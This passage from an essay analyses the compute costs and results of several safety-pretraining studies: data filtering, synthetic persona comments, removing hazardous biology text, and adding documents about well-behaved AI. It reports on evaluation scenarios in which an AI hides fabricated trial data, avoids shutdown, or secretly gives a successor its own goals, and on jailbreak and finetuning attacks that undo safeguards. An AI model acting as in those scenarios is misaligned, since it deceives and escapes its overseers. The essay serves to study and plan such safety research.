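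The token count is the weaker part of the estimate for Maini and colleagues' models. The researchers scored 600 billion tokens for safety, and the follow-up uses a 600-billion-token budget for what it describes as the same setup. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* says the released model was trained on ten times as many tokens as its own 100 billion, or about a trillion. The benchmark results don't show which figure is right. The final recipe in *Safety Pretraining* scored 33.3% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, while the corresponding model in the follow-up scored 12.7%. Longer training could explain the gap, but scores on the six other benchmarks that both groups used differ by less than three points, so different test settings are at least as likely. At a trillion tokens, each model would have taken 7,700 to 9,000 H100-hours.

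The study needed about eight pretrained models. One was unaltered, five were for the steps above, and two had the tag in a different share of positions, one in 3% and one in 10% instead of 5%. If all eight were trained in full, together they took 37,000 to 43,000 H100-hours at 600 billion tokens each, or 61,000 to 72,000 at a trillion. The totals would be lower if some of the comparisons used shorter runs.

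### Starting the change partway through

If safety data works just as well when it enters late in pretraining, several arms can share the first part of a run. Sam and colleagues studied timing for a different reason, but their design shows how much computing this sharing could save. They introduced the rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, and used only harmless text before that point. Another model, labelled 100%, trained on harmless text throughout. They tested each of the three starting points with and without the tags, which makes seven models in total.

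The best starting point depended on how they generated the answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were safest right after pretraining, and the one trained only on harmless text was least safe. This supports the earlier finding that filtering alone doesn't help. After finetuning on math problems, starting at 20% worked best. When the software discarded candidates that were likely to lead to the tag, starting at 0% was best, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the tag stands for.

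An automated attack gave the opposite result for some models. The attack searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request so that the model begins its answer with "Sure". Models that discarded tagged candidates were much more robust to it when the changes had started at 20% or 60% than at 0%. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no clear difference.

These models differ in how much safety data they contain as well as when it starts. A run that starts at 60% contains less than half as much as one that starts at 0%. Sam and colleagues argue that the amount cannot explain everything, because the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest. This rules out a simple "more is better" rule, but there could still be an ideal amount. A cleaner test would keep the total amount of safety data fixed and change only its position. The study also averages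 over five random seeds for sampling answers, which measures how much one model's answers vary but not how much a second pretraining run would differ from the first.

An early start didn't reduce general ability. The average over seven benchmarks was 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for harmless text throughout. Most of the difference comes from TriviaQA, where the model with the earliest start scored 12.7% and the two lowest scores were about 6%. Rewritten harmful documents keep their facts, so models trained on more of this text may have learned more facts.

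Seven separate runs at 4,600 to 5,400 hours each would take between 32,000 and 38,000 H100-hours. Because every delayed run starts with the same harmless text, the researchers could have trained the harmless-only model once and branched the delayed runs off it at 20% and 60% of the way through training. Branching would not affect the results, since all the runs have the same total length and can follow the same learning-rate schedule. The seven models would then need 3.24 trillion tokens of training instead of 4.2 trillion, which would save 23% of the compute, or about 7,400 to 8,600 H100-hours. The quoted time of 6 to 7 days applies to each variant, which suggests, but does not prove, that the researchers trained each one separately. Finetuning took far less compute, at about 16 H100-hours per model.

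### The same experiment at 1.7 and 3 billion parameters

The timing study used one model size, so it could not show whether the effect of timing changes as models grow. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* repeated its main comparison at two sizes, and its training costs are the best documented of the studies in this range.

Its aim was to introduce the values of the future assistant during pretraining. The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, safety, relationships and power. A language model then added a short first-person comment to about a tenth of the documents, reflecting on each document in light of the constitution. Around half of the commented text came from documents the classifier had flagged as harmful, and the rest from a random selection of harmless ones. In post-training, the assistant's answers used the same first-person voice, to connect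 the assistant with the author of the comments.

At each size there were five arms:

- The standard arm has no comments.
- The filtered arm doesn't learn from documents flagged as harmful.
- The early arm has comments throughout pretraining.
- The late arm has comments only in a final stage, which replaces the last tenth of the standard run.
- The combined arm has comments throughout and then sees them again in the final stage.

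Filtering usually makes it necessary to repeat text, but the filtered arm avoided this because the software left the harmful documents in place and ignored them when calculating the loss. The order and content of all the other text stayed the same, though the model learned from about 5.5% fewer tokens. This kind of filtering saves no GPU time, since the model still processes the documents it does not learn from.

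The full runs took 790 GH200-hours for 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and 6,300 for 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. At the speeds measured for these runs, the six-operations rule gives about 740 and 6,020 hours. Adding half the attention correction raises these estimates to about 790 and 6,380, within about 1% of the reported hours.

The comments added almost nothing to the training time, because they make up only 0.55% of the tokens and the researchers fitted them into sequences of fixed length. Padding added more, because each document selected for comments had its own sequence of 2,048 tokens and the average document filled only about half of it. These sequences made up 19.4% of the total, so a little under a tenth of the positions the GPUs processed were padding. All the arms had the same layout, which kept the comparison fair but made every run longer than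 the text required.

Padding mattered more in the final stage of the late and combined arms, where every document had comments. That stage took about 220 hours at the smaller size and 1,900 at the larger one. The stage it replaced would have taken a tenth of a full run, or about 630 hours at the larger size. The researchers expect that packing several documents into each sequence would remove most of the extra time.

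Reusing earlier runs saved far more computing time than the padding wasted. The late arm continued from the standard run and the combined arm from the early run, so the researchers needed only three full runs and two final stages at each size. This comes to 2,800 GH200-hours for the smaller models and 22,700 for the larger ones. Training all five larger models separately would have taken about 34,000 hours. To find out which features of the comments mattered, the researchers trained seven variants at the smaller size, which took another 5,500 hours. In total, the pretraining runs took about 31,000 GH200-hours, or about $85,000 at the October transaction price for H100s, not counting the GPU time for writing the comments.

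At both sizes, training with comments from the start made the models follow the constitution more closely. Each test question presents a realistic situation and four possible actions, only one of which is consistent with the constitution. The model does not see the constitution during the test. On the harder questions, the early arm led the late arm by about 7 percentage points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. On the full set of questions, the lead stayed about the same.

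The largest change was on a set of moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug are fabricated, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep getting the drug. The measure is how often the model prefers the risky option, which here is hiding the fabrication. With the smaller model, the early arm's rate was about 4 points lower than the late arm's and about 2 points lower than the standard arm's. With the larger model, the gaps were 19 and 18 points, respectively.

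A study that stopped at 790 hours per run would therefore have found little effect on the dilemmas. This is the best argument in these studies for using more compute, but it comes from only two model sizes, and the larger run had both more parameters and far more text, about 167 tokens per parameter instead of 59. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would help separate the effects of model size and amount of text, and would take about 3,950 GH200-hours per full run. Each arm also appears to have had only one random seed, so some of the increase could be ordinary variation. A rise from 4 points to 19 seems large for that, but nobody has measured how much these scores vary between runs.

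Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, did not follow this pattern. All the arms with comments did better than the standard and filtered arms, and the late arm did at least as well as the early one at both sizes. This roughly matches the results of Sam and colleagues, who found no general advantage in starting at the beginning when they used ordinary sampling. A project concerned only with jailbreaks could probably start from an existing pretrained model and save most of the GPU-hours, but one that aims to change how a model weighs values may need the full run.

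Both kinds of improvement depended on the training that followed. When the researchers used ordinary post-training answers instead of ones in the voice of the comments, the early arm lost most of its advantage on the dilemmas. Finetuning on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and including comments from the start gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. The early arm kept its lead on values after the chemistry training, though all the models got worse. These later stages use few GPU-hours, so it makes sense to test several of them on each pretrained model before pretraining another.

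The table gives the pretraining costs of the four studies. The totals for *Safety Pretraining* and the timing study assume that every model was trained in a separate full-length run.

| Study | Parameters and tokens | GPU-hours per full run | Models trained | Total GPU-hours | Basis for the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million; 3.32 billion | 7–10 (A100) | 18, plus 30 shorter finetuning runs | 200–270 | Estimate from the formula, uncertain by a factor of about two |
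| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion; 600 billion or about 1 trillion | 4,600–5,400 or 7,700–9,000 (H100) | about 8 | 37,000–43,000 or 61,000–72,000 | Inferred from the timing study; token count uncertain |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion; 600 billion | 4,600–5,400 (H100) | 7 | 32,000–38,000 | Reported number of GPUs and approximate days |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, smaller size | 1.7 billion; 100 billion | 790 (GH200) | 5 arms, 2 of them branched, plus 7 variants | 8,300 | Reported, and consistent with the formula |
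| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, larger size | 3 billion; 500 billion | 6,300 (GH200) | 5 arms, 2 of them branched | 22,700 | Reported, and consistent with the formula |

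## What the 6.9-billion-parameter model suites cost

Two research teams have run this kind of experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, and a full run took 15,600 to 20,000 GPU-hours on H100-class hardware, compared with 6,300 for the 3-billion-parameter models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Both teams used the Pythia 6.9B design and published the speed their GPUs reached, so readers can check the GPU-hours against the operation count.

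### Removing hazardous biology from the training text

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and change them. Safety training applied after pretraining gives such a model little protection, because a few hundred steps of finetuning usually undo it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on very little text about dangerous biology would be harder to misuse.

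All the models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, half of it from the web and the rest mostly scientific papers, instruction examples and Wikipedia. The models differed in what a filter had removed from this data. The filter first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on risky subjects. If a document contains at least two of them, a small classifier estimates whether its content is hazardous. Only 8.42% of the web documents met this threshold, so the slower classifier didn't have to process the rest.

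The strong-filter arm skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document. The weak-filter arm did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it used the classifier and dropped 4.96% of the documents instead of 9.36%. Both arms repeated some text to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered arm.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they removed 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly without seeing the question text. In another version, the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

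| Arm | WMDP-Bio without guessable questions | WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing when they rated the answers separately, and roughly halfway to that level on the other version. General knowledge hardly changed. The results don't show which filter is better at removing hazardous knowledge, because the gaps are small and the order reverses between the two versions. Sampling error alone is about 1.6 points on the 868 questions left in the first version.

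The researchers then attacked the models by finetuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers on the hazardous subjects. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much finetuning as models with the best post-training safeguards. An attack of this size took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours, so computing cost would not stop an attacker from finetuning further. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text on the subject would be harder to obtain than the computing time. Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the hazardous information, because the filtered models could use it to answer correctly.

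Filtering's apparent durability depends heavily on the measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Finetuning a filtered model on about 0.1 million tokens of medical papers lowered its loss on such papers to that of an unfiltered model. The filtered models in the biology experiment withstood 3,000 times as much text. However, loss on medical papers also reflects vocabulary and style, which a model can probably relearn much faster than the facts needed for an exam. Medicine is also a broader subject, and the *DETER* models were smaller and had much less training. The two results don't contradict each other, but the claim that filtering resists 300 million tokens of finetuning holds only for the biology tests that O'Brien and colleagues used.

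### How 15,632 GPU-hours follow from the operation count

O'Brien and colleagues start from the six-operations rule but replace the six with 8.32, the number of operations per parameter per token that they measured in their own runs:

8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹ parameters) × (5.50 × 10¹¹ tokens) = 3.14 × 10²² operations

Their H100s averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the run's total operations by this speed gives 56.3 million GPU-seconds, or about 15,632 GPU-hours. On 128 GPUs, the run would take about 122 hours, or five days. At the October transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $43,000.

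As in the Pythia runs, activation recomputation adds two operations to the six, and attention accounts for most of the remaining 0.32. (The derivation puts the backward pass at two operations instead of four, which must be a slip, because the forward and backward passes would then add up to four instead of six.)

O'Brien and colleagues report a utilization of 56%, which is 558 trillion FLOP/s divided by the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. But this figure includes the repeated forward pass as useful work. If we count only the six operations that the model requires, the speed is 558 × 6 / 8.32, or about 402 trillion FLOP/s, which is 41% of the peak. The published settings also list an 8-bit number format, which is faster than 16-bit arithmetic. If some layers used it, the 16-bit peak is too low a baseline and the true utilization is below 41%.

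The simple formula would have given a good estimate without any of these details. Six operations per parameter per token come to 2.26 × 10²² operations, which would take 15,900 H100-hours at 40% utilization, within 2% of the reported figure. The more cautious assumption of 30% utilization gives 21,200 H100-hours.

Using the same formula with the published 56%, however, gives 11,300 GPU-hours, which is 28% too low because the formula leaves out the repeated work that the 56% includes.

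Recomputing activations took up to a quarter of each run, or about 3,900 GPU-hours. Switching off recomputation would save most of that time if the activations fit in memory without making the batches on each GPU too small.

The team also appears to have saved computing time by branching its eight finished base models from four shared pretraining runs. It published only four versions of the 500-billion-token pretraining stage, one for each filter setting. Four pretraining runs and eight midtraining runs come to about 68,000 H100-hours, while eight separate full runs would have taken 125,000. The project's $476,000 computing contract probably paid for much more than these models.

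### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues changed what the model reads about AI. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or harm people, and a model that later plays the part of an AI assistant might pick up its behavior from them. The study compares four main arms:

- The unfiltered arm keeps whatever the web text contains about AI.
- The filtered arm drops documents that discuss AI or show other intelligent non-human characters in a bad light, about 9% of the pretraining text.
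- The misalignment arm adds synthetic documents in which an AI takes a harmful action, equal to about 1% of the training text.
- The alignment arm adds the same proportion of documents in which an AI considers the harmful action and decides against it.

The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the AI's own. The harmful choice always brings the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The researchers averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt because models of this size often pick whichever option comes first.

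The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The first and last columns cover the same questions, but the last gives the results after all the models received the same post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Arm | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Scenarios not covered | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
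| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misalignment documents | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Alignment documents | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is far too large to come from the choice of prompt. A more serious concern is that the synthetic documents may have taught the model the answers, since the researchers wrote about 2,800 of them for each covered scenario. The fall from 40% to 6% on scenarios the documents didn't cover makes this less likely. But both sets of scenarios came from the same kind of AI safety literature and had the same two-choice format, so the uncovered scenarios still resembled the training documents. Fiction about friendly AI characters in ordinary settings worked much less well, which suggests that the documents have to resemble the situations in which the model should behave differently.

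Other results limit what the 9% means. Under the same instruction, post-trained versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 with about 7 billion parameters chose the harmful action 8% and 13% of the time, without any alignment documents deliberately added to their training. Those models had far more training, so the comparison is not controlled, but it shows that a low score is possible by other means. When the researchers finetuned all four arms on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The alignment documents gave no consistent protection against this.

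### Why the later runs took more GPU-hours

Tice and colleagues trained on 256 GH200s of Isambard, a British public computer. They report about 449 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and about 20,000 GPU-hours for a full run including post-training. Each model would cost about $35,000 at $1.75 per GPU-hour, or about $55,000 at the October transaction price for H100s. They call the hours H100-hours in one place, but the two GPUs have nearly the same peak speed, so this hardly affects the estimate.

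The model and the amount of web text were the same as in the biology study, but the reported GPU-hours were 28% higher, mostly because training ran more slowly. At 449 trillion FLOP/s instead of 558 trillion, the same 3.14 × 10²² operations take 19,400 GPU-hours. The table adds the other known differences, estimated from the published settings assuming the speed stayed constant throughout.

| Difference from the biology study | GPU-hours added | Running total |
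|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 15,630 |
| Lower speed per GPU | 3,790 | 19,420 |
| Midtraining on sequences of 16,384 tokens instead of 2,048 | 460 | 19,880 |
| 1% more text, from the synthetic documents | 190 | 20,070 |
| Finetuning on about 4 billion tokens of conversations | 180 | 20,250 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 30 | 20,280 |

The total is within 2% of the reported 20,000. Post-training accounts for only about 1% of it, partly because the researchers cut the answer pairs to 2,000 tokens. This left 87% of the answers complete and made that stage nine times as fast.

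The calculation also shows that the 449 trillion figure includes recomputation, which Tice and colleagues don't specify. If the figure counted only the six required operations, pretraining and midtraining would have taken about 14,000 GPU-hours per run, and nothing else in the project could account for the other 6,000.

They report 57% utilization, measured against 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, an estimate of the fastest speed an H100 can sustain in practice, instead of the official peak. This makes the figure not directly comparable to the 56% in the biology study. The table compares the two studies on the same basis.

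| | O'Brien and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 128 H100s | 256 GH200s |
| Speed per GPU, including repeated work | 558 trillion FLOP/s | 449 trillion FLOP/s |
| Share of the practical maximum | 70% | 57% |
| Share of the official peak | 56% | 45% |
| Utilization, counting required operations only | 41% | 33% |

Tice and colleagues don't explain the lower speed. One likely cause is that they spread the same batch of 4.2 million tokens over twice as many GPUs. Each GPU then did half as much work before exchanging results with the others, so communication took a larger share of the time. Using 128 GPUs might have lowered the total GPU-hours, but the run would have taken longer.

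### What the teams saved and what they gave up

Tice and colleagues used O'Brien and colleagues' published unfiltered model instead of pretraining their own, and repeated only the midtraining. This saved about 17,700 GH200-hours, nearly the computing time of a whole arm. They say open releases of software and data let them concentrate on the alignment changes. However, the baseline was pretrained on a different machine, and the arms with synthetic documents saw the web text in a different order. These differences cannot explain a drop from 45% to 9%, but they could affect small differences in general ability. The unfiltered arm averaged 49% over seven benchmarks and the alignment arm averaged 45%, and Tice and colleagues say the order of the text may have contributed to this gap.

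They saved even more compute by adding the documents late. In one set of models, the synthetic documents appear only in midtraining, which takes about 2,200 GPU-hours. In another, a finished base model trains on just 1 billion more tokens, half of them synthetic. That takes about 45 GPU-hours, estimated the same way, plus about 210 for post-training. The total is little more than 1% of a full run.

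| When the alignment documents appear | Harmful choices before post-training | Harmful choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout training | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Last billion tokens only | 1% | 15% |

These figures are for the covered scenarios, without the instruction to be harmless. Before post-training, models did better when the documents were added later in training. After post-training, the model trained with documents throughout did best, but the version that used the least compute was only two points behind. That 45-hour version is a reasonable starting point for anyone who only wants a model that scores well on this test.

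The late versions cannot replace the full runs for every purpose. After post-training, the model trained on misalignment documents throughout made fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered one (27% against 35%), while models trained on them only late made more (45% to 46%). Late insertion alone would therefore suggest that such documents do lasting harm, the opposite of what full runs alone would suggest. Full runs are also the only way to measure the effect of the AI stories already spread through web text, because models are exposed to those stories throughout pretraining.

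The best time to make a change may also depend on model size. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text and also trained their models, at regular intervals, to predict it badly. Starting this training after 60% of pretraining gave the most resistance to finetuning. Starting early was clearly worse overall in their smaller models, but at 521 million parameters it kept about 85% of that resistance and did less damage to other knowledge. Skipping post-training to save computing time can hide differences between arms, since the arms in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* differed little until that stage.

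The eleven base models for which Tice and colleagues report misalignment rates took roughly 90,000 GPU-hours to train, counting shared stages once. Training each model separately from start to finish would have taken about 220,000 GPU-hours in total.

O'Brien and colleagues saved computing time by ending training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio. Citing cost and logistics, they kept the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. Each further 100 billion tokens would have taken about 2,800 H100-hours per arm. But 50% is a low threshold on a test where picking the longest answer gives 46%. The unfiltered model scored only 11 to 18 points above guessing on the harder versions, so it was hard to tell a good filter from a very good one. Longer training would also have shown whether the effect of hazardous documents that the filter misses builds up over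 time.

Tice and colleagues also trained several fairly weak models instead of fewer strong ones, to test more kinds of training text. These models could not handle long tasks with tools, so they could only be tested on what they would choose in a short scenario. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would carry out the harmful plan. Training fewer models would not have changed this much. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so halving the number of models would have let the team train models only 41% larger, or about 9.7 billion parameters.

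Smaller models would have needed much less compute. By the six-operations rule, a 1-billion-parameter run by Glarou and Jaggi takes about 380 A100-hours at 30% utilization, equivalent to 120 H100-hours. But results from small models can understate an effect. Undoing Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method took 3 times as much finetuning as undoing filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much at 1 billion. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that filtering becomes more effective as training compute grows. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual tokens made training 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the unwanted subject. Small models are therefore useful for ruling out methods that damage general ability, but a weak effect in a small model is a poor reason to abandon a method.

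Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs with a second random seed. They cite other research in which training was fairly stable from one seed to the next. But two of the biology models, which shared the same pretraining and differed only in the midtraining filter, scored 47% and 54% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The filter may have caused part of that gap, but a two-point difference between late and early insertion is clearly too small to rely on. Repeating all four main arms with a new seed would take about 80,000 GPU-hours, including a second run of the borrowed baseline. Repeating only the last billion tokens and the post-training would take about 250 GPU-hours per seed, but would miss any variation that arises earlier in training.

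## Costs that the reported training runs leave out

The GPU-hours in the last two sections mostly cover training the finished models. Teams also use computing time to prepare data, find good settings, repeat runs that went wrong and test the results. For models with 6.9 billion parameters, data preparation and testing probably add less than 10% to the total, while repeated training can double it or more. For smaller models, preparing the data can take more GPU time than training on it.

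### An itemized budget

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) report their computing time unusually fully. They studied image generators instead of language models, but the experimental design is the same. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each of seven image collections, which differed in size and in the share of unsafe images, from none to 9.6%. On a set of mostly adversarial prompts, the model trained without unsafe images still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the model trained on the highest share.

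| Item | H100-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling 7.94 million training images as safe or unsafe | 370 | 11% |
| 21 pretraining runs | 2,581 | 76% |
| 7 finetuning runs | 235 | 7% |
| Generating about 1 million test images | 142 | 4% |
| Scoring the test images with four classifiers | 44 | 1% |
| Measuring image quality | 15 | 0.4% |
| Total | about 3,400 | |

Seven of the 21 pretraining runs produced the main models. Eight repeated two of the conditions with new random seeds, four tested other text encoders, which turn a prompt into numbers, and two trained a model three times as large. A standard run took 103 to 123 H100-hours, depending on how much longer the two larger models took. The seven main models therefore used 720 to 860 H100-hours, at most a quarter of the total.

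The team later added 11 pretraining runs as further controls, using GB200s, a newer NVIDIA product. That round took another 2,900 GPU-hours: about 1,000 for pretraining, 1,500 for labeling and 400 for generating and scoring images. Neither budget includes failed or exploratory runs, so both totals are probably too low.

### Labeling and filtering

A classifier that labels training text needs only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter per token. Training the model takes six. If the classifier has C parameters and reads all the text, labeling takes this share of one training run's operations:

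2CD / 6ND = C / 3N

The toxicity classifier that Korbak and colleagues used has 124 million parameters, the same as the models they trained, so labeling the text took about a third as many operations as one training run. They needed to label the text only once for the six toxicity runs, which tested different objectives, so labeling added about 6% to the total operations of those runs. For code style, they used an ordinary checking program, which needs no GPU.

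Labeling data with a large classifier can take more compute than pretraining. If the 7-billion-parameter classifier in *Safety Pretraining* processed all 600 billion tokens in full, it performed 1.4 times as many operations as one training run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. In the image study, the first round of labeling used a 7-billion-parameter classifier and took at least as many GPU-hours as three standard training runs. In the second round, labeling took more GPU time than pretraining.

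O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword search so that their classifier didn't have to process most of the documents. They estimate that the whole filtering process took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of one training run. Half of those operations were used by a language model that wrote extra training examples for the classifier. Running the finished classifier on the pretraining and midtraining text took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 0.25% of a run.

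The filtering run used 80 H100s for about 1.5 days, or about 2,880 GPU-hours. That is 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours it took to train one model, and would cost about $7,900 at the October transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour.

Both figures can be right because the 0.83% measures operations on GPUs, while the 18% measures the time for which the GPUs were reserved. Dividing the classifier's operations by 2,880 GPU-hours gives an average of 7.4 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, less than 1% of the H100's peak. O'Brien and colleagues don't report how busy the GPUs were, but the keyword search ran on ordinary processors and covered about 500 million documents. The GPUs may have sat idle for much of the search. Reading files and splitting long documents for the classifier would also have slowed them down.

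A team that rents its GPUs could avoid most of this cost by finishing the keyword search on a machine without GPUs. Even at 5% utilization, the classifier would take only about 430 H100-hours. If the team saves each document's score, it can also try several thresholds without rerunning the classifier.

The computing time for filtering is also shared across models. Training all the models that O'Brien and colleagues released took about 68,000 H100-hours, so the 2,880 hours of filtering add only about 4%.

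### Writing synthetic documents

Tice and colleagues generated 14.9 million documents about AI systems, or about 11 billion tokens. They used four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters and two commercial ones, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. If a 32-billion-parameter model had written everything, the number of operations would be

2 × (32 × 10⁹ parameters) × (11 × 10⁹ tokens) = 7.0 × 10²⁰

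Generation takes about 2% as many operations as one of the reported training runs. That would be about 500 H100-hours at 40% utilization, but generation rarely gets close to 40%.

During training, the whole text already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens each time it reads a parameter from memory. A model that writes text must finish each token before starting the next, so the GPU has to read all the parameters again for every new token, and it uses each one only once per document in progress.

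Writing many documents at the same time helps because the GPU can use each parameter it reads for all of them. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and requires two operations per token, so with a batch of 100 documents the GPU performs 100 operations for every byte it reads. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (989 trillion operations and 3.35 trillion bytes per second), so it would need a batch of around 300 documents to keep its arithmetic units busy.

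When a model generates documents, GPU memory is usually the first limit. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 of an H100's 80 GB, and the GPU must also store intermediate values for every token of every unfinished document. It reads those values at each step, and a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount read per document.

A utilization of 5% to 20% seems reasonable for generation. The 11 billion tokens would then take 1,000 to 4,000 H100-hours, or 5% to 20% of one full training run. A 12-billion-parameter model would need about three-eighths as many hours. But some of the models that Tice and colleagues used write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning was as long as the document, the GPU-hours for those models would double.

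Even 4,000 GPU-hours of writing synthetic documents would be less than 5% of the time needed to train the study's eleven base models. The version that needs the least compute adds the documents only in the last billion tokens. Training then takes about 45 GPU-hours, but writing the 500 million synthetic tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would take another 45 to 180, so anyone planning such an experiment should budget for the writing first.

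Rewriting existing text can take even more compute. At the same utilization, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 2,200 to 9,000 H100-hours to produce the 100 billion tokens of rewritten documents in *Safety Pretraining*, and about 1,000 more to read the originals. The rewriting therefore probably took about as much GPU time as training one or two of the study's models.

Later teams can avoid some of these costs. Tice and colleagues have released their synthetic documents and filtered text, and O'Brien and colleagues have released their data and filtering code.

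### Searching for good settings

A new training objective may need a different learning rate or batch size than the standard objective. Korbak and colleagues tuned both for every combination of task and objective, and again for every combination of the objective's own settings, such as the threshold for counting a sentence as bad.

The number of runs in such a search grows quickly. If a team tries three learning rates and two batch sizes, each configuration needs six runs. With one configuration for the standard objective and three for each of the five alternatives, every task would need 96 runs, and three tasks would need 288. At 7 to 10 A100-hours each, 288 full-length runs would take 2,000 to 2,900 A100-hours, 16 times as much as the runs that produced the study's 18 final models. The real search may have been smaller or used shorter runs.

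Even this hypothetical search would cost only $3,000 to $4,300 at $1.50 per A100-hour, but a search of six full runs at 6.9 billion parameters would take more than 90,000 H100-hours. O'Brien and colleagues did almost no tuning, which they give as one likely reason why other open models of similar size scored higher. Arms that differ only in their data can share one set of settings, and a poor choice will usually affect them all similarly. Skipping tuning is riskier when the objective changes, since a method may look bad only because its learning rate was wrong.

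### Failed and repeated runs

Biderman and colleagues give the clearest account of repeated training. Training one model at each of the eight Pythia sizes took 136,070 A100-hours. They trained this set twice, and did the same for a second set that used data with near-duplicates removed. All four rounds took 544,280 A100-hours, four times as much as a single set.

In the first round, some models used a different batch size from the rest, and the two largest followed a different learning-rate schedule. The team retrained every model to remove these minor differences and to save more checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training). The changes did not significantly affect the findings. At $1.50 per A100-hour, the second round cost about $408,000.

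The published total is probably too low. It is the second round's hours multiplied by four, but the first round ran without Flash Attention, software that made each GPU much faster.

Most papers don't list repeated runs, so readers have to infer them from the budget. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000. The released models took 68,000 H100-hours. If the contract had covered only those hours, the price would have been $7 an hour, far above the going rate for long rentals. At $2 an hour, the contract would have covered 238,000 GPU-hours, 3.5 times what the released models needed. At $3.50, it would have covered 136,000, twice what they needed.

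Failed training may explain only part of the difference. Some of the contract money may have gone to filtering, testing the training software, and idle GPU time. A team that reserves 128 GPUs for several weeks pays for them even while it fixes a bug.

Unsuccessful ideas also take computing time. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their filtered models more resistant to misuse by adding documents with false information about biology. They repeated the midtraining stage twice for this, using about 2,800 H100-hours, and found no clear benefit over filtering alone. They published the result and the models, but a project that leaves such an attempt out of its paper will seem to have used less computing time than it did.

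### Extra seeds

Friedrich and colleagues trained five models with different seeds for each of two conditions, 0% and 1.2% unsafe images. The eight additional runs took 820 to 980 H100-hours, slightly more than the seven main models together.

Repeating the runs was worthwhile because a single pair could have shown a difference as small as 2 points or as large as 7, while the average difference was about 4. With 1.2% unsafe images, each of the five models averaged between 21.6% and 22.0% unsafe output. With none, the averages ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%.

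The published confidence interval for the models trained without unsafe images is 16.7% to 18.8%, but it was calculated as if 25 sets of generated images were independent, when they come from only five models. Using each model's average widens the interval to roughly 15% to 20%, which still doesn't overlap with the other condition. The results table has the same numbers in its first row and first column for both conditions, which looks like a copying error. Without that row and column, the models trained on safe images still differ by about 4 points.

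Repeating only the baseline and the most important altered arm is a sensible compromise, but even this is expensive for larger models. Biderman and colleagues decided against training Pythia with 25 seeds because it would have cost about $10 million. That figure matches the cost of training 25 copies of both sets of Pythia models at roughly $1.50 per A100-hour.

### Post-training, evaluation and storage

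Post-training adds little compute for large models. Tice and colleagues used only about 1% of a full run's compute for it, even with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 answer pairs. In the image study, finetuning took a larger share, about 34 H100-hours per model, because it ran for a fifth as many steps as pretraining.

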